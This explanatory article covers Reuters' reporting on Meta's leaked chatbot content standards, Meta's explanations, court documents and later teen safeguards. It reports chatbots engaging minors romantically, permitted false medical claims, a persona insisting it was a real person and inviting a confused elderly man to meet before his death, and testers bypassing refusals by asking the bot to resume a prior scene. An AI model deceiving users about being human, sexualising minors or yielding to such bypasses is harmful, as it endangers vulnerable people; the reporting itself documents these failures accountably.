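# Meta's response to the Reuters investigation of its chatbot rules, and the policy changes that followed

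## What did Reuters report about Meta's chatbot rules?

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, offers AI chatbots in all three apps. On 14 August 2025 Reuters published two articles by its technology reporter Jeff Horwitz about the company's internal rules for those chatbots. Horwitz had seen a document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" (the Standards), in which Meta told its staff and contractors which chatbot replies to treat as acceptable. These included replies that engaged children in romantic conversation. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages allowing such replies after Reuters asked about them. The second article was about a cognitively impaired man who died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot that he took for a woman. The Pulitzer Prizes honoured the reporting in 2026 and reproduce both articles on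 their website.

### The assistant, the characters and their users

Meta AI is Meta's general-purpose assistant. It is available in the search bar of Meta's apps and in its own app. People use it to plan trips, look things up or make pictures, and they can add it to a group chat by typing its name.

AI characters are chatbots with a name, a profile picture, a personality and often a back story. People message them one to one, as they would a friend. Meta made a few itself, but users made most of the thousands on its platforms with AI Studio, a tool launched in the United States in July 2024 (Meta, 2024). A user chose the character's name, tone and appearance, then kept it private or opened it to anyone on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp or the web. Meta ended the creation of new characters in August 2026, but existing ones stayed active. The assistant and the characters run on the same technology,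 and the Standards applied to both.

Meta offered these products to users aged 13 and older, with one exception. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed to bar registered teen accounts from user-made characters after safety staff and senior executives lobbied him in late 2024, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), which Horwitz wrote before he joined Reuters. When reporters at the technology site 404 Media tried to open AI Studio on Instagram in April 2025 from accounts with under-18 birth dates, they got an error message.

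Teenagers could still use the assistant and the characters that Meta had made. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*, a risk assessment by an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, lists "Big sis Billie" and "Older bro Zach" among the personas that teenagers could message, in the same inbox as their real friends. The assessment also lists user-made characters, so either the block had gaps or the nonprofit was describing the product in general terms. The block relied on the age that users gave at registration, so a 14-year-old who had entered an adult birth date would have got past it.

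### How a content standard shapes a chatbot

Developers can't write all of a chatbot's answers in advance, so they train a language model on a very large body of text and then steer it by having people judge its replies. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes this work on Outlier, a platform through which the data company Scale AI supplies remote workers to clients that include Meta. One contractor reviewed real chat histories from products such as Meta AI and rated each reply against a rubric of written criteria. If a user had asked for a cover letter, she checked that it used the experience he had given and had the right tone. The histories were supposedly anonymous, but Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that contractors on Meta projects had told Business Insider they often saw unredacted personal data.

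Ratings of this kind are used to train the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely and replies like the poorly rated ones rarer. A content standard defines a bad reply for the people who run this process. If the standard classes a type of reply as unacceptable, graders can mark it down and the model learns to avoid it. Graders have no safety reason to mark down a reply that the standard allows, so the model may go on producing it.

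It is less clear how closely Meta's graders followed the Standards. Reuters described the document as a guide for the staff and contractors who build and train the chatbots, but contractors who had spoken to Nieman Lab six months earlier described more ordinary tasks. One had instructions to flag explicit chats and leave them unrated. Even so, a rulebook like this is unusually direct evidence of a company's intentions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called such documents some of the best documentation of how these systems can behave, and regretted that companies keep them confidential.

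Parents had much less information. In April 2025, ConnectSafely's *Parent's guide to generative AI*, which Meta hosts on its website for families, told them that Meta AI was available to everyone and had content standards for what the model could and could not produce. The guide did not describe those standards.

### What the Standards permitted

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the Standards, as did the company's chief ethicist. They may not each have read every example in its more than 200 pages, but their approval makes it hard to regard the document as a stray draft.

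Much of what Horwitz described consisted of examples labeled acceptable or unacceptable. For some image requests, the two versions appeared side by side, which TechRadar's *Meta’s AI chatbot guidelines leak raises questions about child safety* also noted. One entry covered a request for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift. It labeled the topless image "unacceptable" and showed a permitted substitute next to it, in which Swift clutches a very large fish.

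Throughout the Standards, acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable" ones. The Standards set the limits of what Meta would tolerate, and nothing that Reuters quoted instructed a chatbot to flirt with a child. But a grader who looked up a flirtatious reply to a child would have found that it was permitted.

The main rule on children allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Another allowed them to describe a child in terms that show the child's attractiveness, and Meta's staff gave the example of a reply admiring an eight-year-old's body. The document also gave examples of acceptable romantic role-play with a minor, some involving physical intimacy.

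The Standards barred chatbots from describing sexual actions to any minor during role-play. Horwitz's articles do not quote this rule, but *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes it immediately after the permission for romance. The Standards also barred chatbots from describing children under 13 in terms that indicate they are sexually desirable.

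The age in that last rule is odd because Meta offered its chatbots only to users aged 13 and over, so the stricter limit covered children who were not supposed to be using them. The passages Reuters quoted had no equivalent limit for users aged 13 to 17, and ruled out only descriptions of sexual acts.

Other parts of the Standards had nothing to do with children:

- **False medical information.** A chatbot could tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals. The stated reason was that Meta had no policy requiring information to be accurate. Yet the Standards also barred Meta AI from giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice in words such as "I recommend", so the rules restricted the form of the advice more tightly than its truth.
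- **Demeaning statements about race.** The Standards prohibited hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics. Under that exception Meta AI could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Dehumanising people remained off limits.
- **False stories.** Meta AI could write an article claiming that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, provided that it added a disclaimer saying the claim was untrue.
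- **Violent images.** Meta AI could show adults, including elderly people, being punched or kicked, but had to stop short of death or gore.

Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that some of these choices puzzled her, including the passage on race. She distinguished between a platform letting a user post something offensive and a platform producing it with its own software. She said the legal consequences of that difference were unsettled, but the two cases were clearly different morally and technically. Social media companies have long defended permissive rules as tolerance of what their users say. That defence is harder to apply to a chatbot, because its words are the company's own product.

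### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

The companion article was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from Piscataway, New Jersey. He had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the focus he needed to cook professionally. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the earliest available appointment was three months away. Facebook was his main social outlet outside the family.

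He began exchanging messages with Big sis Billie on Messenger. Meta had introduced the original Billie in 2023 as one of 28 AI characters, many tied to celebrities. The character had the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner and the role of a supportive older sister. Meta withdrew the 28 characters less than a year later but kept a variant of Billie running, with a different face and the same opening message.

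Wongbandue's family gave Reuters the full transcript, which is only about a thousand words long. His first message was a single letter, apparently a typing error. The chatbot's replies were flirtatious from then on, although he never said he wanted romantic role-play. He mentioned his stroke and his confusion. The chatbot said it had more than sisterly feelings for him and suggested meeting in person. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it assured him that it was and gave him a New York street address and a door code.

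A notice at the top of the screen warned that AI had generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it out of view. The letters "AI" were in small type under the character's name. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared beside the profile picture.

On the evening of 25 March 2025, Wongbandue left home with a suitcase to catch a train to New York. His wife and daughter had spent the day trying to talk him out of it, and his son had called the police, who said they could not stop him. He fell near a car park at Rutgers University and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March, after three days on life support. Meta declined to comment on the death.

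The Standards are relevant to Wongbandue's case because of what they omitted, not because of their provisions on children. Horwitz found no restriction in the document on chatbots telling users that they are real people or proposing to meet them. The chatbot gave Wongbandue his reason for the journey, though it did not cause his fall. His daughter Julie thought that he would probably not have believed anyone was waiting for him if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter tried Big sis Billie and other Meta personas and found that they still offered themselves as romantic partners, often suggested meetings unprompted, and still insisted that they were real.

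### What earlier reporting had shown

The business magazine Fast Company had reported that Meta's chatbots behaved this way before Reuters did. In February 2025 it described sexually suggestive characters on AI Studio, including some that their makers had designed to seem underage, according to a later summary in the student newspaper Scribe.

The Wall Street Journal's investigation followed on 26 April. Its reporters had held hundreds of test conversations since January, some from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Both Meta AI and user-made characters engaged in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors. Meta AI often refused at first, but testers could regularly get past the refusal by asking it to return to the previous scene.

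Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative of ordinary use. Fortune (2025) reported two days later that the company had nevertheless changed its products. One change gave registered teen accounts a separate version of Meta AI that refused to go beyond kissing. The chatbot could therefore still engage in romance with teenagers up to that point, which is roughly the limit the Standards were later found to set.

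The Wall Street Journal also offered an explanation for this behavior. At a 2023 hacker conference, participants competed to make companies' chatbots misbehave, and Meta's was harder to provoke than its rivals' but also duller. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious. According to people familiar with the episode, Meta then loosened its rules and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content, despite staff warnings that this would expose minors. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. Two of Horwitz's sources for his Reuters reporting gave a similar account of meetings in 2024, saying Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

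Officials had also taken notice before August. On 27 May 2025, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and counterparts from 27 other states wrote to Meta's chief legal officer, relying largely on the Journal's findings. They asked whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow sexual or romantic role-play, whether users under 18 could still access it, and whether Meta intended to stop that. They wanted answers by 10 June.

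The public did not see the text of the rules until August. A test conversation shows what a chatbot did on one occasion, but not whether the company intended that behaviour or had failed to prevent it. Some of the behaviour the Journal found clearly broke Meta's own rules, and one employee had warned in an internal note that the AI would do this within a few prompts, even with a user who claimed to be 13. But the Standards described romantic conversation with minors as acceptable, which showed that Meta had intended to allow it.

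In 2026 Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham won the Pulitzer Prize for Beat Reporting, an award for sustained coverage of a single subject. The winning work included both chatbot articles, and the rest covered fraudulent advertising on Meta's platforms. The citation credited the pair with revealing Meta's willingness to expose users, including children, to scams and manipulation by AI.

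## What did Meta say, and does its explanation hold up?

Meta answered mainly through its spokesman Andy Stone, who told Horwitz that the company should never have allowed such conversations with children. He called the passages permitting them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta had removed them. He also said Meta had clear policies against content that sexualises children and against sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but admitted that it had enforced them inconsistently.

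Meta therefore accepted that the document was real and that the passages were wrong, and denied only that they had ever been company policy. If that is true, deleting them fixed most of the problem. But if Meta had chosen to allow romantic chats with minors, it is still unclear who made that choice and whether the same thinking shaped the rest of the rules.

### Policies, examples and notes

Stone gave a fuller account to the technology site The Verge, whose report appears in techyes' *Meta ai rules chatbots romantic minors*. He said that teams working through hypothetical scenarios had produced "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" that were separate from the policies. By this account, the policies were sound, but somebody had written bad guidance on how to apply them. Stone did not explain who had added the notes or how long they had been in the document. In *A Conversation with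 Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz recounted that Meta also said its senior policy staff had never meant to authorise these conversations.

A rulebook of more than 200 pages could easily contain a few examples that contradict its own rules, but the passages Reuters quoted don't divide neatly into rules and examples. The entry about the eight-year-old gave a prompt in which the child undresses and asks for the chatbot's opinion, then an acceptable reply, and then the reason that it is acceptable to describe a child in terms that show their attractiveness. That reason is a general rule, which a grader could have applied to conversations for which nobody had written an example. The same is true of the sentence permitting "romantic or sensual" conversations. Horwitz told Hendrix that this was an operational document Meta used to train its model, not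 a loose set of thoughts about what the guidelines should be.

Horwitz did not quote the text of Meta's policies, so Stone's description is the only guide to what they covered. That description plainly rules out the reply to the eight-year-old, but it is less clear that it rules out a chatbot flirting with a 15-year-old, because a company might not count romance as sexualisation. The Standards made that distinction when they barred descriptions of sexual acts with minors but allowed romantic role-play. Some of the passages that Stone called inconsistent with Meta's policies may therefore have been consistent with them as he described them.

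His admission about enforcement has a similar weakness. Social networks usually enforce a rule by finding and removing posts that break it, but much of the enforcement for a chatbot happens earlier, in training. A grader who passed a flirtatious reply because the Standards called it acceptable was following instructions. Poor enforcement can explain the explicit role-play that The Wall Street Journal had found in April 2025, which the Standards prohibited, but not romantic replies that the Standards permitted.

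### What Meta removed and what it kept

After questions from Reuters in early August 2025, Meta deleted the language that allowed its chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. It also deleted sample replies, including one in which the chatbot leads the user to a bed. On the day of publication, Horwitz told Hendrix that this language was definitely gone but that Meta was still revising the document.

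Stone said Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters had raised. These included rules that let chatbots give false information and engage in romantic role-play with adults, according to the companion article reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes. Meta had no comment on the examples about race, the British royal, Taylor Swift or violence. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, noted that Stone had not said the company would now ban racist statements.

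The deletions therefore did not change the rules most relevant to Thongbue Wongbandue. He was an adult, and Meta still allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with adults. The Standards had also never restricted chatbots from claiming to be real people. Meta would not tell Reuters why it let chatbots make that claim or start romantic conversations. It said only that the chatbot that had invited Wongbandue to New York was not Kendall Jenner and did not claim to be her.

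Meta also declined to give Reuters the revised document. The Heat Initiative, an American child-safety group, demanded that the company release it. Deleting a permission does not create a prohibition, so without the new text, nobody outside Meta could tell whether the rules now prohibited the flirtatious replies they had once listed as acceptable or simply no longer mentioned them. If the rules no longer mentioned them, graders would have to guess.

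### Evidence that the permission was deliberate

The approvals recorded in the Standards are an obvious problem for Meta. Stone's account could still be right if the staff who signed off approved only the policies and others added the notes later. Dated versions of the document would show whether that happened, but Meta included none in its replies to Reuters.

Two senators asked about this gap. Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry and said he intended to learn who had approved the rules and how long they had been in effect, according to The A.V. Club's *Meta chatbots will now avoid bringing up topics like suicide and self-harm*. Edward J. Markey, a Democrat, asked in a letter from his office dated 8 September 2025 how Meta had approved the Standards and how examples were added to them. The campaign group ParentsTogether Action rejected the idea that the passages were an oversight.

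Meta also had good reason to check its rules before August. The Journal published its findings in April, and the attorneys general wrote to Meta in May. Alaska Department of Law's *Attorney General Taylor Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Address AI Sex Exploitation* (2025) summarised their fear that Meta AI might expose children to explicit content and let adults simulate the grooming of minors. Somebody at Meta must have considered how far the assistant should go with teenagers when the company set the kissing limit for teen accounts that spring. This doesn't prove that anyone reread the Standards at the time, but the limit was an odd choice if Meta's policies already forbade romantic conversations with minors.

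Current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use the bots more. Two people also said Zuckerberg had been impatient with cautious product managers, and Meta had no comment on that. The two people's account helps explain why staff might have written permissive rules, but it is weaker evidence about the rules for children, since neither was reported as saying that Zuckerberg had asked for romantic chats with minors.

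Meta's later statements are harder to reconcile with Stone's. On 29 August 2025, two weeks after the Reuters reports, the company announced new limits on what its chatbots would discuss with teenagers. Its spokesperson Stephanie Otway acknowledged to the technology site TechCrunch that the chatbots had been able to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and potentially inappropriate romance in ways Meta had deemed appropriate. She admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025).

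An inadequate guideline is one that a company intended but now thinks is too weak, whereas Stone had described notes that contradicted Meta's intentions. Otway was speaking about several topics at once, and a chatbot can discuss self-harm responsibly, so her words don't imply that Meta had approved every reply in the Standards. But she included romance among the topics on which Meta had a view of what was appropriate for teenagers. In a longer statement quoted by The A.V. Club, Meta called the new limits "an extra precaution" and did not mention an error.

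### The New Mexico documents

More evidence came from a lawsuit that New Mexico filed against Meta in December 2023, before the Standards were public. The state alleged that the company's design choices and deceptive statements exposed children to harm. In 2025 its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sought Meta's chatbot records for the case. Meta objected in a filing of 10 October, calling the request "entirely infeasible" with two months left to gather evidence and four months until trial. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported that Torrez won the dispute at a hearing on 7 November. The case led to a judgment worth $942 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice.

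Some of the internal messages became public on 26 January 2026, in a court filing described in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). The messages with dates were from January to March 2024, well over a year before Reuters asked about the Standards.

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic characters under 18. He did not think this was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block such characters because they sexualised minors. Their concern was close to the one the attorneys general would raise 16 months later, but different from the danger of a teenager talking to a romantic chatbot.

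Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's global policy until early 2025, worried about the teenagers themselves. In an email, he suggested that sexual interactions might become what teenagers mainly used the companions for. He asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", and predicted a backlash.

Other messages concerned Zuckerberg. According to the summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, he thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed", frame its approach around choice and "non-censorship", and let adults have racier conversations about sex. In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. One said that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. According to the same exchange, staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that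 users under 18 would be allowed to use.

That last detail may be the most damaging to Stone's explanation in August. If employees were developing romantic chatbots for minors in March 2024, romance with minors was part of a product plan before it appeared in the leaked rulebook. The messages make it difficult to believe that the idea originated in a careless annotation, but they don't establish that the plan led to the passage, or that Meta released the chatbots in the form the employees described.

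### Meta's reply

Stone accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking documents" to give a false picture. He told Reuters that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage characters for romance. This claim had a basis in a February 2024 message, in which an employee whose name the filing redacted reported that Zuckerberg held roughly those views.

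Stone went further in posts on X, arguing that this message contradicted the Reuters headline, "Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors". Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026) reproduces his posts. Stone quoted the article as saying that Zuckerberg wanted companions blocked from sexually explicit conversations, then added in his own words that this meant conversations with young people. He left out the article's phrase "at least younger teens". That wording leaves open what Zuckerberg wanted for older teenagers. On this point the Standards were stricter than the view the employee attributed to Zuckerberg, since they barred descriptions of sexual acts with any minor.

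The word "explicit" also limits how much the message helps Meta. The scandal was that the Standards permitted romantic and sensual conversations with children, not explicit sex, and a chief executive could oppose explicit conversations while accepting romantic ones. The message supports Stone's complaint about the headline more than his claim that the passages in the Standards were an error. Parental controls are also a curb, and Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reported both Zuckerberg's opposition to explicit conversations with minors and his alleged rejection of the controls.

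John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, raised a better objection. A friend with long experience in a large company had warned him that a manager's claim about what the chief executive said is not the same as the chief executive saying it. Employees may invoke the boss to win an argument. Gruber agreed, and noted that the filing contained only other people's claims that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls. The evidence on the controls is two steps removed from Zuckerberg, because an employee was reporting what the generative AI leaders had said about his decision. Reuters stated that the documents cited in the filing included nothing written by Zuckerberg.

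However, the message Stone relied on was also an employee's account of what Zuckerberg believed. If such accounts are too unreliable to show that he rejected parental controls, they are also too unreliable to show that he ordered protections for younger users. The meeting summary is probably better evidence than either account, since it was written to record a discussion. But its clearest statement about sexual conversation concerned adults, and Reuters did not report what the more restrictive proposal contained.

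### Which readings the evidence allows

Meta's claim of error is most believable for the passage about the eight-year-old. Meta did not offer its chatbots to children of that age, and none of the messages that Reuters quoted shows anyone at the company wanting the chatbots to admire a young child's body. An annotator may have applied a permissive rule in a way that senior staff would have rejected if they had noticed. Even then, Meta would have to explain how the passage got through an approval process that included its lawyers and chief ethicist.

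The explanation is much weaker for teenagers. The March 2024 messages, the limit Meta chose in April 2025 and Otway's acknowledgment all suggest that Meta had decided some romance with minors was acceptable. They come from different people at different times, and two of the three come from Meta's public conduct. Most likely, Meta meant to allow teenagers romantic conversations short of explicit sex, and called this a mistake once the rules became public.

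New Mexico's stronger allegation, that Zuckerberg drove the company to reject its safety staff's advice, remains less certain. The documents are consistent with it, but also with product leaders using his general dislike of restrictions to get their way. Daring Fireball set aside the question of his personal role, reasoning that Meta had released the chatbots for teenagers to use and that its chief executive was presumably responsible for that.

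## What did Meta change for teenagers and their parents?

In August 2025, Meta said its chatbots should not have romantic conversations with teenagers. Over the next fourteen months, it trained the chatbots to follow that rule, withdrew AI characters from teenagers and gave parents a partial view of what their children discuss with Meta AI. Several changes took effect long after Meta announced them, and two of the three parental controls it promised in October 2025 had still not appeared by early December 2026.

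### The interim limits of August 2025

On the day of the Reuters report, Andy Stone said Meta no longer allowed its bots to have flirtatious or romantic conversations with children, according to TechCrunch's *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*. At that point Meta had only deleted text from a document, and a model trained under the old rules doesn't change its behaviour until the company retrains it or adds a filter.

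On 29 August, Meta announced that it would train its chatbots not to engage with teenagers on self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or potentially inappropriate romance, and to direct them to expert resources instead (Zeff, 2025, *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users*). Stephanie Otway conceded that Meta had previously considered some of these conversations appropriate. Meta called the changes interim, and Otway said the work was already in progress but gave no completion date.

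Meta also limited teenagers to AI characters that promote education and creativity. Zeff gave "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl" as examples of the sexualised user-made characters on Meta's platforms. Meta had reportedly already barred registered teen accounts from such characters, so it may have aimed the new limit mainly at its own companions, such as Big sis Billie.

The Decoder summarised the new rule as a ban on any romantic content, but the phrase "potentially inappropriate" left Meta room to decide that some romance was acceptable. Parents got no new tools. Otway would not say how many of the chatbots' users were minors, so outsiders could not tell how many people the changes affected.

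### The rules given to contractors

In September 2025 Business Insider obtained the guidelines that Meta's contractors were then using to train the chatbots, and published an excerpt. The guidelines were much more specific than Otway's statement. According to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, they barred the chatbots from romantic role-play with minors and from advising minors about potentially romantic or intimate physical contact. Under the second rule, a chatbot would probably have refused to tell a 15-year-old how to go about a first kiss.

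The guidelines also barred chatbots from playing a minor in a romantic scene, whatever the user's age. This addressed the objection Meta's head of child safety policy had raised in 2024.

The guidelines still allowed chatbots to explain in general terms how grooming works, discuss child exploitation in an academic or preventive context, and give minors non-sexual advice about social problems, according to Fox News. Stone told Business Insider that the guidelines reflected Meta's policy against sexualised or romantic role-play involving minors, and that Meta had other guardrails.

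The guidelines still treated children under 13 differently from older teenagers. Fox News listed a ban on sexualising children under 13 "in any way", but no equally broad rule for those aged 13 to 17. The old Standards had made a similar distinction, but it mattered less now that the ban on romantic role-play covered everyone under 18. The remaining difference may have a harmless reason, such as allowing factual answers to a 16-year-old's questions about sexual health. The excerpt doesn't show whether it does, and Meta did not publish the rest of the guidelines.

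### The 13+ content setting

On 14 October 2025 Meta announced that Teen Accounts on Instagram would by default show only what a teenager might see in a PG-13 film. PG-13 is the American rating that warns parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. Meta said the same restrictions would apply to AI chats (Ortutay, 2025, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*). Three days later Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in the post *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that the AI changes had begun rolling out in English in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.

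Teenagers need a parent's permission to loosen the default setting. According to Meta's guide for families, a parent can give it only with supervision switched on. Parents who want something stricter can choose Limited Content, which filters out more posts, narrows search results and removes comments. Meta did not extend that option to its assistant until July 2026.

A film rating is a poor guide to how a chatbot should handle romance. Many PG-13 films are love stories, so a chatbot could flirt with a teenager without going beyond what such a film would show. The teenager would also be taking part in the romance rather than watching it. The protection against romantic chats came from the separate training rule, which Meta later described as part of the 13+ setting.

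### The parental controls promised in October

On 17 October Meta announced three controls for parents. They would be able to turn off their teenager's one-to-one chats with all AI characters, block individual characters, and see the topics their teenager discussed with the characters and with Meta AI. Mosseri and Wang said Meta would begin releasing the controls early in 2026, first on Instagram, in English, in the same four countries.

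Ortutay pointed out that day that parents would not be able to turn off the Meta AI assistant. Meta said it was keeping the assistant available because it offered useful information and educational opportunities and already had protections for teenagers. But the assistant had also engaged in sexual role-play in The Wall Street Journal's tests, and the plan fell short of the off switch for generative AI that staff had sought in 2024.

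Parents could already see whether their teenager was chatting with AI characters, and they could limit total time in an app, including time spent with AI, to as little as 15 minutes a day. Because that limit covers the whole app, it also reduces the time a teenager has for messaging friends.

### The pause on AI characters

Meta changed its plan before delivering any of the three controls. On 23 January 2026 it said it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide, starting "in the coming weeks". Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*, noted that Meta announced this quietly, in an update to the October post, days before a trial in New Mexico was due to begin. The pause did not apply to adults, and teenagers could still use the assistant.

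Meta said it was building a new version of the characters, and that the parental controls would apply to it. Fox Business' *Meta to suspend teens’ access to AI characters amid safety overhaul* reported that the control for blocking characters had not launched. The new characters would stick to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*).

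That description makes the pause harder to understand, because Meta had said in October that it already limited teenagers to characters focused on the same subjects. Perhaps the company doubted that the limit was working, or did not want to build parental controls for characters it was about to replace. In its statement, Meta said only that the new version would give people a better experience.

The pause was in place by June 2026, when Meta's help page for parents included statements that users under 18 could chat only with Meta AI and that Meta had removed their routes into AI Studio. By early December, more than ten months after the announcement, no reports had appeared that the characters were back for teenagers. In August, Meta had also stopped all users from creating new characters, which may mean that it had lost interest in the product generally.

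For now, the two controls over characters would have no effect. The pause goes further than either of them because it covers every user Meta identifies as a teenager, including those whose parents would never have used the controls. But Meta calls the pause temporary, and it alone will decide when to end it.

### The film-rating dispute and the first topic insights

In April 2026 Meta reached an agreement with the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the Hollywood trade body behind the PG-13 rating, over Meta's use of that rating as a comparison. On 16 April it edited the October post to reflect the agreement. The post now describes responses "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+ and parent feedback", whereas reports from October 2025 had used "PG-13". Meta added that it had not worked with the MPA, that the MPA was not rating content on Instagram or endorsing the settings, and that its own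 moderation systems differed from a film ratings board. On 7 May it made similar edits to a post about topic insights that it had published two weeks earlier.

These edits corrected an impression that parents could easily have formed, that an outside board had judged the chatbots' replies. Such a board watches a film before giving it a PG-13 rating, but Meta had always written and applied its own standard for AI replies. The edits did not change what a chatbot could tell a teenager.

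Meta released topic insights, the first of the three promised controls, on 23 April (The American Bazaar, 2026). They were available to supervising parents in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Brazil. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) said that other countries would follow within weeks. Parents can see what their teenager has asked Meta AI about over the past seven days in Facebook, Messenger or Instagram, but not WhatsApp, with a separate list for each app.

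Parents see lists of at most ten topics, such as School, Entertainment or Relationships, but not the questions or the replies. Teenagers can see the lists too. A topic appears even if Meta AI refused to answer, but very short messages may produce no topic.

Parents can tap a topic to see the categories within it, but according to Meta's help page, a question in any one category brings up the whole list for that topic. The Relationships topic includes couples, friendships, parenting, self-identity and "interactions with AI". One of Meta's examples for this topic is a question about helping a friend whose siblings ignore him. A parent looking at the list could not tell whether their teenager had asked that question or tried to start a romance with the chatbot.

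The insights are also available only to families that have set up supervision. Meta reported that the number of American teenagers enrolled had more than doubled in a year, but it did not give the figure.

### Alerts about suicide and self-harm

On 16 July 2026 Meta began alerting parents when a teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. Topic insights would be a poor way for parents to learn of such a risk, since a broad heading such as Health and Wellbeing also covers fitness. The alerts went first to parents using Instagram's supervision tools in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, with a worldwide release due by the end of the year, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026).

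A dedicated AI system looks for conversations in which a teenager refers, even subtly, to hurting themselves. A person reviews each flagged conversation before Meta sends an alert, and Meta also notifies the parent when the teenager's intention is unclear. Reviewers can catch false alarms but not conversations the system missed. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI* that the alert includes advice on how to raise the subject but not the teenager's message.

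Meta also asked more than 75 clinicians who specialise in teenagers' mental health to review the assistant's replies to hundreds of prompts. Meta (2026) said it was using their comments to make the assistant acknowledge a teenager's feelings and avoid ending the conversation too abruptly. This was a sensible refinement of the August 2025 rule, because a chatbot that simply declines to discuss suicide may leave a teenager without a useful reply when they most need one.

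Meta also announced in July that its Limited Content setting now applied to Meta AI, which would decline a wider range of prompts from teenagers whose parents had chosen that setting. Meta said it was still building a way to contact emergency services when a user of any age appeared to be at imminent risk of suicide.

### Supervision in the Meta AI app

Until October 2026, teenagers could avoid topic insights by using the separate Meta AI app. Meta began to close that gap on 5 October by bringing supervision to the app (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Parents can see seven days of topics there and switch their teenager to Limited Content. *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (MediaPost, 2026) described the release as global. Limited Content makes the assistant more cautious but doesn't let parents turn it off, an option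 Meta had ruled out a year earlier.

### How Meta decides who is a teenager

All these protections depend on Meta knowing a user's age. Anyone whose stated birthday makes them 13 to 17 gets the teenage rules. For users who claim to be adults, Meta uses age prediction, an AI system that estimates whether they are under 18, and applies the teenage rules to those it suspects are. Meta applied the same criteria to the pause on AI characters, according to Mosseri and Wang's post, as updated in January 2026.

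Checking for teenagers who pose as adults is better than relying on the birthday alone. But Meta did not explain in its announcements what evidence the system uses or how often it is wrong. A teenager it misses gets the adult product, including AI characters, and an adult it wrongly flags loses access to those characters. The check also would not help with a ten-year-old who claims to be 14, because it looks only for teenagers posing as adults.

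Age prediction can put a suspected teenager on the 13+ setting, but topic insights and alerts still require a parent with a linked account. Meta's August 2026 settlement with state attorneys general requires stronger age checks. PPC Land reported that the settlement's deadlines run from 27 August.

### One teenager under each set of rules

The table shows how Meta's rules, as the company described them, would apply to a 15-year-old in the United States who has given Meta a true birthday, has a supervising parent, and tries to start a romantic conversation with a chatbot. The chatbots' behavior may not always have matched these rules.

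| Date | Rule in force | What it meant for the teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025, before the deletions | The Standards allowed romance with minors but not descriptions of sexual acts. | The chatbot could play along. Meta AI was supposed to stop at kissing. |
| 14 August 2025 | Meta said it no longer allowed romance with children. | The chatbot should have refused, but Meta had not yet announced new training. |
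| 29 August 2025 | Meta was training its chatbots to avoid potentially inappropriate romance. | The chatbot should have changed the subject once the training took effect. Companions built for romance were off limits. |
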